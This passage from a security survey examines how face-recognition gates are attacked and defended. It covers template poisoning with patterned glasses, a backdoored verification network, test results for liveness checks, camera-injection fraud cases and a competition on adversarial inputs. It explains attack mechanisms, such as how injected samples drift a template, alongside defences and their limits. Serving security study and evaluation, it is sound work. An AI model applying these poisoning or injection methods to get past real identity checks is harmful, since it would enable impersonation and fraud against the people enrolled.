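Faces change with age, beards and lighting, so some systems add new pictures to a user's template after enrolment. Supervising enrolment does not protect such a template, because the later updates are unsupervised. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2020), in *Biometric Backdoors*, studied an attacker who repeatedly presents himself in specially coloured glasses. The glasses make his face similar enough to the victim's, as the network measures it, for the system to accept each picture and store it. The stored pictures gradually shift the template towards the attacker's face until the system accepts him without the glasses.

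Suppose a gate stores ten samples of an employee's face, accepts any face within a distance of 1 from their average, and adds each accepted sample to the store. The attacker's bare face is at a distance of 1.6 from the average. If he presents a sample at the edge of the accepted range, in the direction of his own face, the average moves towards him by 1/11. The next such sample moves it by 1/12, and each further sample moves it slightly less. After three samples the average has moved by 0.25, and after nine by 0.62, which brings his bare face within range. If the gate had started with 100 samples, ten such samples would have moved the average by only about 0.09.

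A gate that measures the distance to the nearest stored sample is far easier to poison. The attacker's first injected sample is 1 away from the old average, and his bare face is only 0.6 away from that sample, so one injection is enough to get him admitted.

The experiments show the same pattern. The researchers simulated the attack on 1,000 attacker-victim pairs with three networks, and counted it as a success when the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. Each range spans the results for the three networks.

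| How the system judges a new face | After 1 injection | After 3 injections | After 10 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average of the stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to the nearest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A learned boundary around the stored samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

In these white-box experiments, the attacker knew the network and the update rules. He did not have the victim's template, so he used one photograph in its place. When he had to prepare the glasses on a different network, the success rate fell to about 15%. In most of the failures, the system accepted none of his pictures, so the poisoning could not begin.

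The first successful injection is already a false acceptance, because the attacker has to evade the classifier to make it. Poisoning therefore does not help him get in the first time, but it lets him get in later without the disguise. Poisoning may also be harder than the figures suggest. The researchers added the glasses to the pictures by computer instead of making real ones, and they set the thresholds so leniently that about 1% to 3% of strangers would match, at least 90 times the rate NIST's guidelines allow.

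The victim is unlikely to notice the attack, since the system rejected hardly any more or fewer of his own pictures than before. In an earlier experiment by Biggio and colleagues, false rejections rose above 40% after five injected samples. That system held fewer samples and discarded the oldest, so the attacker's samples replaced the victim's instead of being stored alongside them. A victim who keeps being refused will probably enrol again, which removes the injected samples. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018) reported an error rate of more than 50% after adding a single crafted image to a system's training data. That shows how fragile a small store of samples is, but an overall error rate doesn't show whether the attacker could get in.

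The updates themselves leave a trace. Lovisotto and colleagues reasoned that poisoned samples all pull the template the same way, while genuine changes scatter. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the directions from the template's centre to two successive samples, then

cos θ = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

is close to 1 when both point the same way. A check on this value caught more than 99% of the attacks by the second injection. The price was a false alarm for about 5% to 8% of genuine updates, and up to 15% for people who had started to wear glasses, because these also pull the template in a consistent direction. The attackers in this test made no attempt to get around the check, so a better-informed one might do better.

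A false alarm does little harm if the system only declines to store the picture. Some systems avoid the problem by asking for a password before each update. This is a nuisance on a phone but reasonable at a gate where few templates change in a day. An operator can also keep the original enrolment pictures and periodically compare the current template with them.

### A network trained to admit one face

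Careful enrolment and fixed templates don't help if the attacker has tampered with the network itself. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a network that works normally for everyone except one person, whom it accepts as anybody. That person's face works because the attacker trained the network to accept it, whereas a master face is one that an attacker finds for a network he hasn't changed.

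The network takes two photographs and estimates the probability that they show the same person. It learns from millions of pairs labelled "same" or "different". In a small share of the pairs, the researchers replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same". The network learned to answer "same" for any pair that includes the attacker's face. The attacker does not need to know whom he will impersonate, and can even pass as people who enrol after the training.

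Three of the researchers took turns as the attacker and used new photographs from different cameras to try to pass as each of the 5,749 people in LFW.

| Share of altered training pairs | Success with one photograph | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% |
| 3% | 85–98% | about 99% |

On an ordinary test of 6,000 pairs of photographs, the untampered network was right 94.5% of the time and the tampered ones between 93.1% and 94.4%, a difference too small to worry a buyer. The test cannot reveal the backdoor because none of the photographs show the attacker's face.

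Both versions matched faces poorly by the standards of a secure gate. Even the untampered network accepted the researchers as somebody else about once in 100 comparisons. A more important limitation is that the backdoor was in the network's last layers, which compare the two faces, and the earlier layers, which produce the embeddings, were left unchanged. A gate that compares embeddings by cosine similarity has no such final layers, so the attacker's face would have to work as a master face, which is difficult when the templates are well separated. Tampering might still place the attacker's embedding near that of one chosen employee, but getting him accepted as anybody should be much harder.

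Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the training, as a company that trains and sells such networks would. Few intruders have that control. The evidence is hidden in the network's parameters, and the researchers left methods for finding it to future work. However, at a gate that searches all its templates, the attacker would match nearly everyone at once, which software could easily flag.

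A check on the model's origin has to establish who trained it, on what data, and whether anyone has altered it since. A digital signature can establish only the last of these. It would reveal whether someone replaced the file during delivery, but a dishonest supplier can still sign a tampered network.

### How the preparation changes the risk

An evasion attacker has to reach the camera, and for the most reliable methods he also needs access to the network or a similar one. For a morph or a patched enrolment, he mainly needs the cooperation of another person, who can be identified and may reveal the attack. The log then records the intruder's entries under the accomplice's name. With a drifting template or a backdoored network, it records them under the name of an innocent employee, who may have trouble explaining them.

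An intruder who wears patterned glasses at the door takes them home again, leaving the operator with a video and perhaps records of a few failed attempts. Poisoning leaves an altered photograph, template or network with the operator or the passport authority, where an investigator can find it months later. Until it is found, the alteration keeps working, so the intruder can return every day without a new disguise, and he looks more like someone who belongs there after each uneventful visit.

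Most defences at the gate do little at that point. The liveness check correctly finds a living person, the limit on attempts hardly matters to someone who passes on the first or second try, and his face has no pattern to detect. The operator instead has to protect the enrolment desk, the update rules and the purchase of the software. The repair also depends on what the attacker changed. Enrolling everyone again under supervision removes a poisoned template but not a backdoor, which also requires replacing the network. The operator of a border gate can't use either repair against a morph, because the false reference is in the traveller's passport and remains usable until the passport expires or the issuing authority cancels it.

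## Independent tests of the defences

Liveness checks at the gate cannot catch a poisoned template, but they are the main protection against someone who turns up with a photograph or a mask. Their makers publish success rates, but each company chooses its own attacks and volunteers, so buyers cannot compare the figures. NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security test many companies' products against the same attacks.

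### Two error rates for a liveness check

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of presentation attacks that a liveness check takes for genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it takes for attacks. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, calculate both from a score that rises the more a picture looks like an attack. For a threshold T,

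APCER(T) = attacks that score below T / all attacks,

BPCER(T) = genuine presentations that score T or more / all genuine presentations.

Raising T makes the check flag fewer genuine users (a lower BPCER) but miss more attacks (a higher APCER). Neither rate means much alone, since a check that never flags anything has a BPCER of 0% and an APCER of 100%. NIST therefore holds one rate at 1% and reports the other. It suggests limiting BPCER at automated border gates, where attacks are rare and each false alarm takes up an officer's time, and limiting APCER where fraud is expensive, as with bank accounts.

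An attack that the liveness check misses causes a false acceptance only if the matcher also accepts the face. If the liveness check misses 7% of attacks and the matcher accepts 90% of those, 6.3% of all attacks succeed.

### NIST's test of 2023

In January and February 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms to NIST, which ran them on about 20,000 stored pictures of attacks and about 21,000 genuine ones. The algorithms were passive, meaning they did not ask the person to do anything, and they used only ordinary colour pictures.

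Five of the nine attack types could be used for impersonation. NIST described only the types that several developers could already detect. This avoids giving attackers a list of promising methods, but buyers cannot tell how hard the undisclosed attacks are to carry out.

| Attack | Pictures | Attacks missed by the best algorithm, with 1% of genuine pictures flagged | Genuine pictures flagged by the best algorithm, with 1% of attacks missed | Attacks missed by four algorithms combined, with 1% of genuine pictures flagged |
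|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a tablet | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% | 20% | 10% |

The first two rows come from the same photographs. Error rates rose for every algorithm when the edges of the paper or tablet were out of view, so the algorithms had apparently relied partly on those edges or the hands holding it.

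The last row shows a possible drawback of high security. At the office gate with 2,000 decisions a day, a check that flags 20% of genuine pictures would stop 400 people. The flood of false rejections described earlier involved the same number, but here the operator's own check would cause them.

Each single-algorithm figure is for whichever of the 82 algorithms did best against that attack, and most of the others did far worse. The best algorithm missed 7% of type 1 attacks, and only six missed fewer than 20%. The median miss rate was about 90%, and NIST lists 13 algorithms as missing every attack.

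The best algorithm also differed from one attack to the next. The one that missed 7% of type 1 attacks missed at least 59% of type 4 attacks, so a customer who bought it for its type 1 result would have been poorly protected against type 4.

The ranking depends on which error rate NIST held fixed. NIST counts any picture that an algorithm cannot process as a detected attack. One algorithm failed to process 1.6% of the genuine pictures, so no threshold could bring its BPCER (the share of genuine pictures flagged as attacks) down to 1%. It therefore shares last place in the first ranking for type 1, which fixes BPCER at that level. It comes first in the second ranking, which limits missed attacks instead, with 6.9% of genuine pictures flagged.

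For the last column of the table, Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the better algorithms. This helps when the algorithms make different mistakes, because one that recognises an attack can outweigh one that misses it. Misses fell from 7% to 0.4% on type 1, but only from 13% to 10% on type 4, which suggests that several of the four missed the same pictures. The team chose the algorithms after seeing their results on these pictures, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Genuine users would also have to wait about 11 seconds per picture if the four algorithms run in turn, or just under 4 seconds if they run side by side, going by NIST's timings.

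Some algorithms performed better on video than on stills, and others performed worse. When NIST compared videos with stills from the same sessions, one algorithm's miss rate fell from 9% on stills to 3% on video, while another's rose from 1% to 4%. The test had only 79 attack videos, so a change of three percentage points represents two or three videos.

These results are a baseline for 2023. They do not cover newer products, cameras that use infrared light or measure depth, or active checks, which ask the user to blink or turn their head. A fixed gate can have its own sensors, so it may do better than any algorithm in the table.

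### Homeland Security's tests since 2024

The Department of Homeland Security tests systems for remote identity checks, in which people photograph themselves with their own phones. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes the 2024 test, for which 661 volunteers took selfies. The test ran passive systems on stored samples and active systems on new attempts. The target was to flag no more than 1% of genuine users.

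Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median system missed 2% of attacks that used photographs shown on screens or paper, the easiest type in NIST's table. The worst system missed 88% of them, although a company had considered it fit for a government test.

The Department of Homeland Security tested 21 systems, 15 of them passive, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. ID R&D says that most of the active systems were too slow and that they flagged older users much more often. The company was promoting its own passive system, but the complaint is plausible because some people find it harder to follow instructions on a phone than to hold still.

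The next test, in 2025, covered six active and 12 passive systems. According to Paravision (2026), one of the participants, it involved 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. The department published the results under aliases, and some companies with good results then identified themselves. The following figures come from two Biometric Update articles, *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

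| System | APCER | BPCER | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds |

Identy.io's system stopped every attack but rejected more than 5% of genuine users, which exceeded the department's limit. Eight of the 12 passive systems kept their false alarms within the limit, but of those only Paravision's also met the limit for missed attacks.

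According to Incode, another participant, the published APCER for each system is the rate for the kind of attack that worked best on it. This is sensible because an attacker who knows the product will pick the most effective attack. Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track* describes a passive system that blocked every attack in one class but still failed to meet the overall limit.

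Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* reports figures the department released in September 2026. The median liveness check passed 96% of genuine users and caught 53% of the presentations with the most successful attack. These figures can't show whether products have improved since NIST's test, because the attacks, cameras and volunteers were different.

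Face matching was far more accurate in the same programme, rejecting 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million comparisons. But those impostors showed their own faces. A good photograph of the right person should pass the matcher, leaving the liveness check as the only obstacle.

The department also measured how often legitimate users fail a chain of checks. The median success rates were 79% for checking the identity document, 96% for liveness and 99% for matching. Their product is 75%, which agrees with the department's finding that about one in four legitimate users failed to complete the whole process. An office gate does not check identity documents every day, and with only the liveness and matching checks, about 95% of its legitimate users would pass at the first attempt.

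### Deepfakes in the next round

Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is extending its RIVR programme to deepfakes, which are artificial or digitally altered pictures of people. Companies can probably apply in December 2026, and testing will run into 2027. The department will regularly update the attacks used in the programme's liveness tests, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for specific attacks.

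The department will ask each company that enters a deepfake detector to contribute 1,000 deepfakes that its own detector catches but others may miss. This is an easy way to build a varied collection, but because the contributor's own detector catches these deepfakes, they cannot reveal an attack that fools every detector in the test. The department is also seeking deepfakes from other organisations, which may fill that gap. It will withhold company names by default in this round and expects to publish them from the next round onwards.

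### No successes in 150 attempts

Suppose a laboratory tries an attack 150 times without success. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^150. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198.

A product that lets through 2% of attacks still has about a one in twenty chance of stopping all 150 attempts in a test. If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

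NIST reports the best result for silicone masks as a miss rate of 0 ± 0. It calculates the margin by repeatedly resampling its test pictures, so the margin is always zero when the set contains no misses. By the rule of three, 207 masked pictures without a miss are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1.4%, at 95% confidence. For the 1,417 photographs on paper or a tablet, the limit is 0.2%.

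The rule assumes independent attempts. If 50 of the pictures show one volunteer in the same mask, they provide much less evidence than pictures of 50 people in 50 different masks. To show that an attack succeeds less than once in 10,000 tries, the limit that NIST's guidelines set for chance matches, a laboratory would need about 30,000 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, and no laboratory is likely to make that many with handmade masks.

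The limit also holds only for the attack the laboratory tried. A thousand failed attempts with photographs don't set an upper limit on the success rate of attacks that use coloured light, reflections or methods not yet invented. A pass certificate is therefore most useful when it states which attacks the laboratory tried, how many attempts it made at each, and what share of genuine users the product refused at the same setting.

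### Why a liveness test does not cover injection

In a test of presentation attacks, every fake is shown to a real camera, and the liveness check looks for the traces that paper, a screen or a mask leaves in the picture. An attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds in a stolen video of an employee leaves no such traces. Even a perfect liveness check could accept the video, because it is a real camera's recording of a living person, even though that person is not present during the check.

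Detecting injection requires evidence that the picture has just come from the system's own camera. This evidence doesn't help against a mask, because the real camera records the mask, so a product needs separate checks for masks and injection. If it stops every mask but accepts half of all injected videos, an attacker who can use either method can succeed half the time. A buyer who saw only an APCER of 0% would not know this, because APCER doesn't count injected videos.

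How much this matters depends on who controls the camera. Ngan and colleagues note that on a personal device, software that imitates a camera is not easy to distinguish from a real one. At an office gate, the camera and its cable belong to the operator, who can lock them away. An attacker who checks in from home on his own phone can tamper with it for as long as he likes.

The European Committee for Standardization has published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing these defences. Under this specification, testers vary the forged picture and the method of getting it into the system separately, because a product might block a forgery sent by one route but accept it by another.

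FaceTec (2025), which makes liveness software, lists its certificates for presentation attacks and injection separately. In an October 2025 test, its product rejected all 48 injection attacks. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 6%. The 48 attacks included several kinds of injection, so there can't have been many attempts at each. In November 2025, the product passed a second test, with more than 40 types of attack, at a level that FaceTec considers equivalent to the "high" level of CEN/TS 18099. Ingenium, the laboratory that ran the second test, is accredited by the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes standards for logging in without passwords.

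Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts* reports that Ingenium's Chris Allgrove considers both injection detection and standards-based testing of it to be still maturing. It is also less clear how often injection detection rejects honest users than it is for liveness checks. A product that refuses modified phones will also refuse their honest owners, and FaceTec's summary does not give a rate for this.

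### A competition on altered pictures

The tests by NIST and Homeland Security do not single out faces with a calculated pattern of small changes. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that did. The organisers gave entrants pictures altered with ten methods. Most of these used gradients or searched for the smallest change that would work, and one evolved its changes by trial and error. The organisers made the pictures to fool a network that was not in the competition, so every attack was a transfer attack.

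The final test used four methods, three of them new to the entrants. Only two of the four were used for the test's 220,000 impersonation attempts, and one of those two was among the original ten. The test also included 44,000 pictures for concealment, which the paper calls "evasion".

In one part of the competition, entrants had to detect altered pictures. The best overall entry missed 0.19% of them and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean ones, or about 69 people a day at a gate that makes 2,000 decisions a day. Another entry flagged only 0.43% of the clean pictures, or about nine people a day, but missed 8.73% of the altered ones. A third flagged no pictures, so it had a perfect BPCER (the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged) but missed every altered picture.

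The winning team trained its detector to identify which of the ten methods had produced a picture, then added up the scores for all ten. The detector performed well on most of the new methods. Every detector did worse on a grid of black lines drawn over the face, which resembled nothing in the training set. The grid was a concealment attack, so it would not have let anyone through a door, but it shows that a detector can be nearly perfect on familiar kinds of alteration and still miss one that any guard would notice.

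In the other part, entrants built networks to recognise faces despite the alterations. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent.

| Entry | Equal error rate without an attack | Impersonation success, familiar method | Impersonation success, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.1% | 19.8% | 6.1% |
| Gradient Ascent (better of two) | 12.9% | 13.9% | 10.9% |
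| SaeidUCC | 39.2% | 46.8% | 47.1% |

Team-Roma won by slightly blurring each picture before passing it to FaceNet, an older network. Blurring removes much of the fine pattern that a gradient attack adds. However, the attacks were not designed to account for the blur. An attacker who expected it could include it among the variations the attack averages over, as with changes in pose or lighting. The competition results don't show how well that would work.

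None of these networks was accurate enough for a secure door. At the threshold that gives an equal error rate of 4.1%, one stranger in 24 matches by chance, about 400 times the rate NIST's guidelines allow. Tremoço and colleagues do not state the threshold at which they counted impersonations. If it was close to this one, the attack's 6.1% success rate is only slightly higher than the 4.1% for a stranger who attempts no attack.

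### Training the network on attacks

SaeidUCC, the entry that came last, used adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct answer for the altered pictures. In its usual form, the developer chooses the parameters θ that

minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here x is a training photograph, y is the person it shows, δ is the alteration, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The developer first finds the alteration within the limit ε that makes L largest, then adjusts the network to reduce L. If finding the alteration takes ten gradient calculations, each training step needs eleven instead of one.

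The failure of SaeidUCC's network under attack in the competition is poor evidence against using adversarial training on a good network, because SaeidUCC's could barely recognise faces even in clean pictures. Its equal error rate on those was 39%, where guessing at random would give 50%.

A better reason to doubt the method is that the limit ε covers small changes to every pixel, which describes an altered file quite well but not patterned glasses or a projector. The method also does nothing about a plain photograph of an employee, because the matcher identifies the photograph correctly. Genuine users may be rejected more often, since the network learns to ignore some detail that would have helped it tell people apart. Tremoço and colleagues note that many defences do worse on clean images, but they don't report a comparison that would measure this loss for a network otherwise suitable for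 a gate.

### Stricter thresholds

An operator can also raise the match threshold, which is a good defence against lookalikes. In Homeland Security's matching test, the median system matched demographically similar impostors 11 times as often as impostors in general, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. If that ratio holds at stricter thresholds, limiting similar strangers to one match in 10,000 requires an overall false match rate of about one in 110,000.

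With a good matcher, a stricter limit turns away few legitimate users. In the airport simulation, the best algorithm still recognised more than 99% of travellers under the stricter limit. But a weaker matcher or an extreme threshold can lock out a large share of legitimate users, as in Wu and colleagues' test.

A higher match threshold also stops some imitations that would otherwise barely pass. It does little against a sharp photograph of the employee, which may score as high as the employee's own face. A threshold high enough to reject the photograph would also reject the employee when their own face scored lower than usual.

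The liveness check has its own threshold, and tightening it helps against photographs and masks. The algorithm that missed 7% of NIST's type 1 attacks while flagging 1% of genuine pictures could have missed only 1% of the attacks at a stricter threshold, but it would then have flagged 10.5% of genuine pictures. At the office gate, that would mean 210 false alarms a day instead of 20. A bank may accept that rate for large transfers, but few employers would accept it for daily entry.

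### Limits on attempts

An attacker's overall chance of getting in rises with the number of attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | 3 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (chance match at NIST's limit) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2% (compatible with a clean pass in 150 tests) | 5.9% | 64% | 87% |
| 13% (best algorithm, NIST's type 4) | 34% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

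The last two columns are the limits in the current edition of NIST's guidelines, SP 800-63B. These limits are suited to random guessing but are much too high for an attacker whose method works one time in 50, though the delays NIST also requires give an operator time to notice the attacker.

A limit of three attempts has almost no effect on most people. If the gate wrongly refuses 5% of attempts, the most that NIST recommends, and the errors are independent, a genuine user fails three times in a row once in 8,000 visits. But the errors are often not independent, and an employee with a new beard or a bandaged cheek may fail three times every morning until somebody enrols him again.

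A limit on failed attempts is also harder to apply at a gate that searches all its templates, because a stranger who fails has not claimed an identity that the system could suspend. The operator can pause the gate after several failures, but then everyone in the queue has to wait. With verification, the system can suspend the claimed identity, but an attacker could use this to lock out its owner.

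### A second factor

NIST's guidelines for logging in to online services allow a biometric only with a physical authenticator, such as a security key or a registered phone. The same idea works at a door, where the second factor is usually a card.

Requiring a card helps even against an ordinary stranger, because the gate then compares his face with one template instead of all of them. A stranger without a card doesn't reach the camera.

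Requiring a card as well also helps where the liveness check is weak. An attacker with a 13% chance per attempt and three attempts gets in 34% of the time. If he also needs the right card and has a 1 in 20 chance of obtaining it before its owner reports it missing, his overall chance falls to 1.7%, assuming the two are independent. No threshold in NIST's test reduces the success of type 4 attacks by a comparable amount without rejecting too many genuine users.

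The drawback is that people forget and lose their cards. If this happens on one entry in 100, the guard at the office gate has to deal with 20 people a day, the same number as with a liveness check that flags 1% of entries. At two minutes each, that takes 40 minutes. The operator also loses the convenience of letting people walk through with their hands full, which may be why he bought face recognition.

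For most staffed offices, requiring a card as a second factor seems better than setting a very strict liveness threshold, because the people it delays have forgotten their card and know how to fix the problem. It is much less useful against an attack with inside help. If an employee lends an intruder a card, or a guard gives a temporary one to anyone who knows an employee's name, the gate again depends on the camera alone.

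## Attacks on systems in use

Most of the attacks that police and prosecutors have documented took place online, where the attacker controls the camera. The attackers usually gave the system a convincing picture of the authorized person instead of searching for a pattern that would make a network confuse two faces. Researchers disagree about whether real attackers have any reason to use such patterns, and the public record is too incomplete to show how often any method works.

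### Videos in place of a live face

In January 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou District said they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, for deceiving a government-run platform's face check. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the two had been active since 2018, and their group issued false tax invoices with a stated value of 500 million yuan (about $76 million). They turned illegally obtained photographs into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths, and fed these to the platform in place of the phone camera's picture. Zhu, in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, reports prison sentences and fines of up to 70,000 yuan for two people in what appears to be the same case, because the district and amount match.

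This was an injection attack. The liveness check failed because it classified animated photographs as live faces. A matcher that accepted the videos still identified the faces in them correctly.

A man in Nanjing used face-swapping software to enter 23 people's accounts on a financial platform. He had bought the personal data of 1.95 million citizens. He stole 15,996 yuan in total and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. The case appears in *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), a machine-written summary of press reports in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Of the online cases, this one is the most similar to passing a physical gate as someone else, because the accounts already belonged to other people.

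Police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 face videos, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). The network's customers used the videos to register fake accounts. Opening an account in a stranger's name harms the stranger, but the fraudster doesn't have to match a template that the stranger had already enrolled with the same company.

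### The Murcia certificates

In August 2026 Spanish police reported arresting a man in Murcia whom they accuse of trying to obtain digital certificates in other people's names. These certificates let their holders sign documents electronically, and police believe he wanted them for later frauds. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* gives the police account. The man appeared on the issuing company's video calls with a forged identity card, while software altered his face to match the photograph on the card. He made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people. During one call the software lagged, and the company's security staff saw his own face for about a second.

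The company had also noticed and reported a series of suspicious requests, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026), although press reports often present the lag in the deepfake as the only thing that exposed the fraudster. Police then traced payments and more than 320 phone lines, most of them registered under stolen identities. A limit on attempts per person would hardly have slowed him, because he made 38 attempts with at least 31 identities and so tried at least 24 of those identities only once.

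The forged card matters as much as the altered face. If software or an employee compares a face on a call with a card held up on the same call, the attacker has supplied both pictures, so a match proves little unless the company also checks the card against an official record. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* describes the case as camera injection and argues that injection-detection software could have protected the company. That is plausible, but such software would not have examined the card.

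Police have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded. Europa Press writes that the man managed to impersonate several victims, which could mean that he obtained certificates or only that he got through some of the calls. The reported charge of forging official documents concerns the cards, so it does not show which of these happened.

### Two synthetic faces at Google

In late July 2026, Google began introducing a selfie video for protecting and recovering accounts, with an active liveness check and defences against deepfakes. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, had an employee try twice to enrol synthetic faces on a Google account the company owned. Both attempts succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection*. The employee used commercially available software for swapping faces and controlling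 the camera picture, and did not build a deepfake model or exploit Google's own systems.

When someone enrolls a face on an account that has none stored, the matcher has no template to compare it with, so only the liveness check and the other fraud checks can reject it. To take over an account with an enrolled face, an attacker would have to produce a picture close enough to the stored template, and perhaps pass other login checks. Reality Defender did not try this and did not take over any account.

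The test therefore shows that liveness detection failed during enrolment with one combination of computer and browser. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, even if the attempts were independent, and two attempts by one person with the same equipment are hardly independent. Reality Defender also had a commercial interest in the result. Because a vendor can publish a successful test and leave a failed one unpublished, a single published success is better evidence that an attack is possible than that it is easy.

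### At physical entrances

There are fewer records of attacks at doors and checkpoints. The morphed passports described earlier are the clearest case in which an automated gate let people through under a false identity.

Other impostors rely on a natural resemblance. In 2026, police at Malaga airport arrested a woman who they say tried to enter Spain on her sister's passport. Sur in English's *Fake lawyer arrested at Malaga Airport after €100,000 Marbella mansion fraud* reports that she had routinely posed as her sister to avoid the police and that her fingerprints confirmed who she was. It doesn't mention an automated gate. In another Spanish case, the news site Noudiari reported that a group charged €400 to €800 to send lookalikes to the language and culture exams for Spanish nationality. Police counted at least ten impersonations and arrested 11 people. People, not machines, apparently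 checked the candidates at the exams.

In these two cases, hiring a lookalike for an exam cost a few hundred euros, while the morphed passports sold for €15,000 to €30,000. A passport can be used many times and at many borders, but the cheaper service may be enough for an intruder who needs to get past an inattentive receptionist once. These prices don't measure the weakness of any classifier.

| Case | Where the attacker intervened | What accepted the false identity |
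|---|---|---|
| Tax invoices, Shanghai | Data path | Liveness check; the matcher correctly recognised the face |
| Accounts, Nanjing | Scene or data path | Face check of a financial platform |
| Fake registrations, Qingdao | Scene or data path | Face checks during registration |
| Certificates, Murcia | Data path, with a forged card as reference | Staff on video calls, if any attempt succeeded |
| Google test | Data path, during enrolment | Liveness check |
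| Morphed passports | Reference picture | Passport office, then the matcher at the gate |
| Sister's passport, Malaga | None; natural resemblance | Nobody on this occasion |
| Nationality exams, Spain | None; natural resemblance | People checking candidates |

### Whether anyone used an optimised input

None of the reports on these cases mentions an optimised adversarial input, such as the patterned glasses or master faces described earlier. Where the reports describe the method, the false picture was meant to look like the right person to both people and machines.

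A fraudster using face-swapping software does not need to calculate how a bank's face matcher will respond to each pixel. The software's developers used gradients, but only to train its neural networks to draw convincing faces in general.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has used such inputs. Police reports describe how a suspect obtained identities and money, and rarely include pixel-level analysis. Some of the 50,000 Qingdao videos could contain an optimised pattern that nobody looked for. However, the fraudsters had little need for one. They already had photographs of their victims, so the liveness check was a bigger obstacle than the matcher.

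### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) argues that attackers subvert machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given little priority to defences against optimised inputs. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples.

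Apruzzese and colleagues then examined phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to collect passwords. A security company gave them data from a working deep-learning detector, which could not confidently classify 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest and found decades-old tricks that still worked. The material published with *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* includes screenshots of 100 such pages.

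This sample would exclude the most successful attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about and that went to an expert for a decision. A page optimised until the detector confidently classified it as harmless would not have been among the 9,000. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and work, but it cannot rule out optimised attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 competition in which entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they didn't know. The winners needed 320 queries, and the third-place team needed 608 but submitted its solution first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers, who usually measure an attack's effort in queries, neglect the attacker's skill and time. Only three of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they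 found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 gave a cost in dollars.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system where an attacker would need to use an altered input that no human could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. For example, someone who wants to stop a self-driving car from seeing a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer's team argues that at a checkpoint like the one Sharif and colleagues had in mind for their patterned glasses, an intruder would prefer a high-quality disguise, because it would also fool a guard who compares his face with the picture on file.

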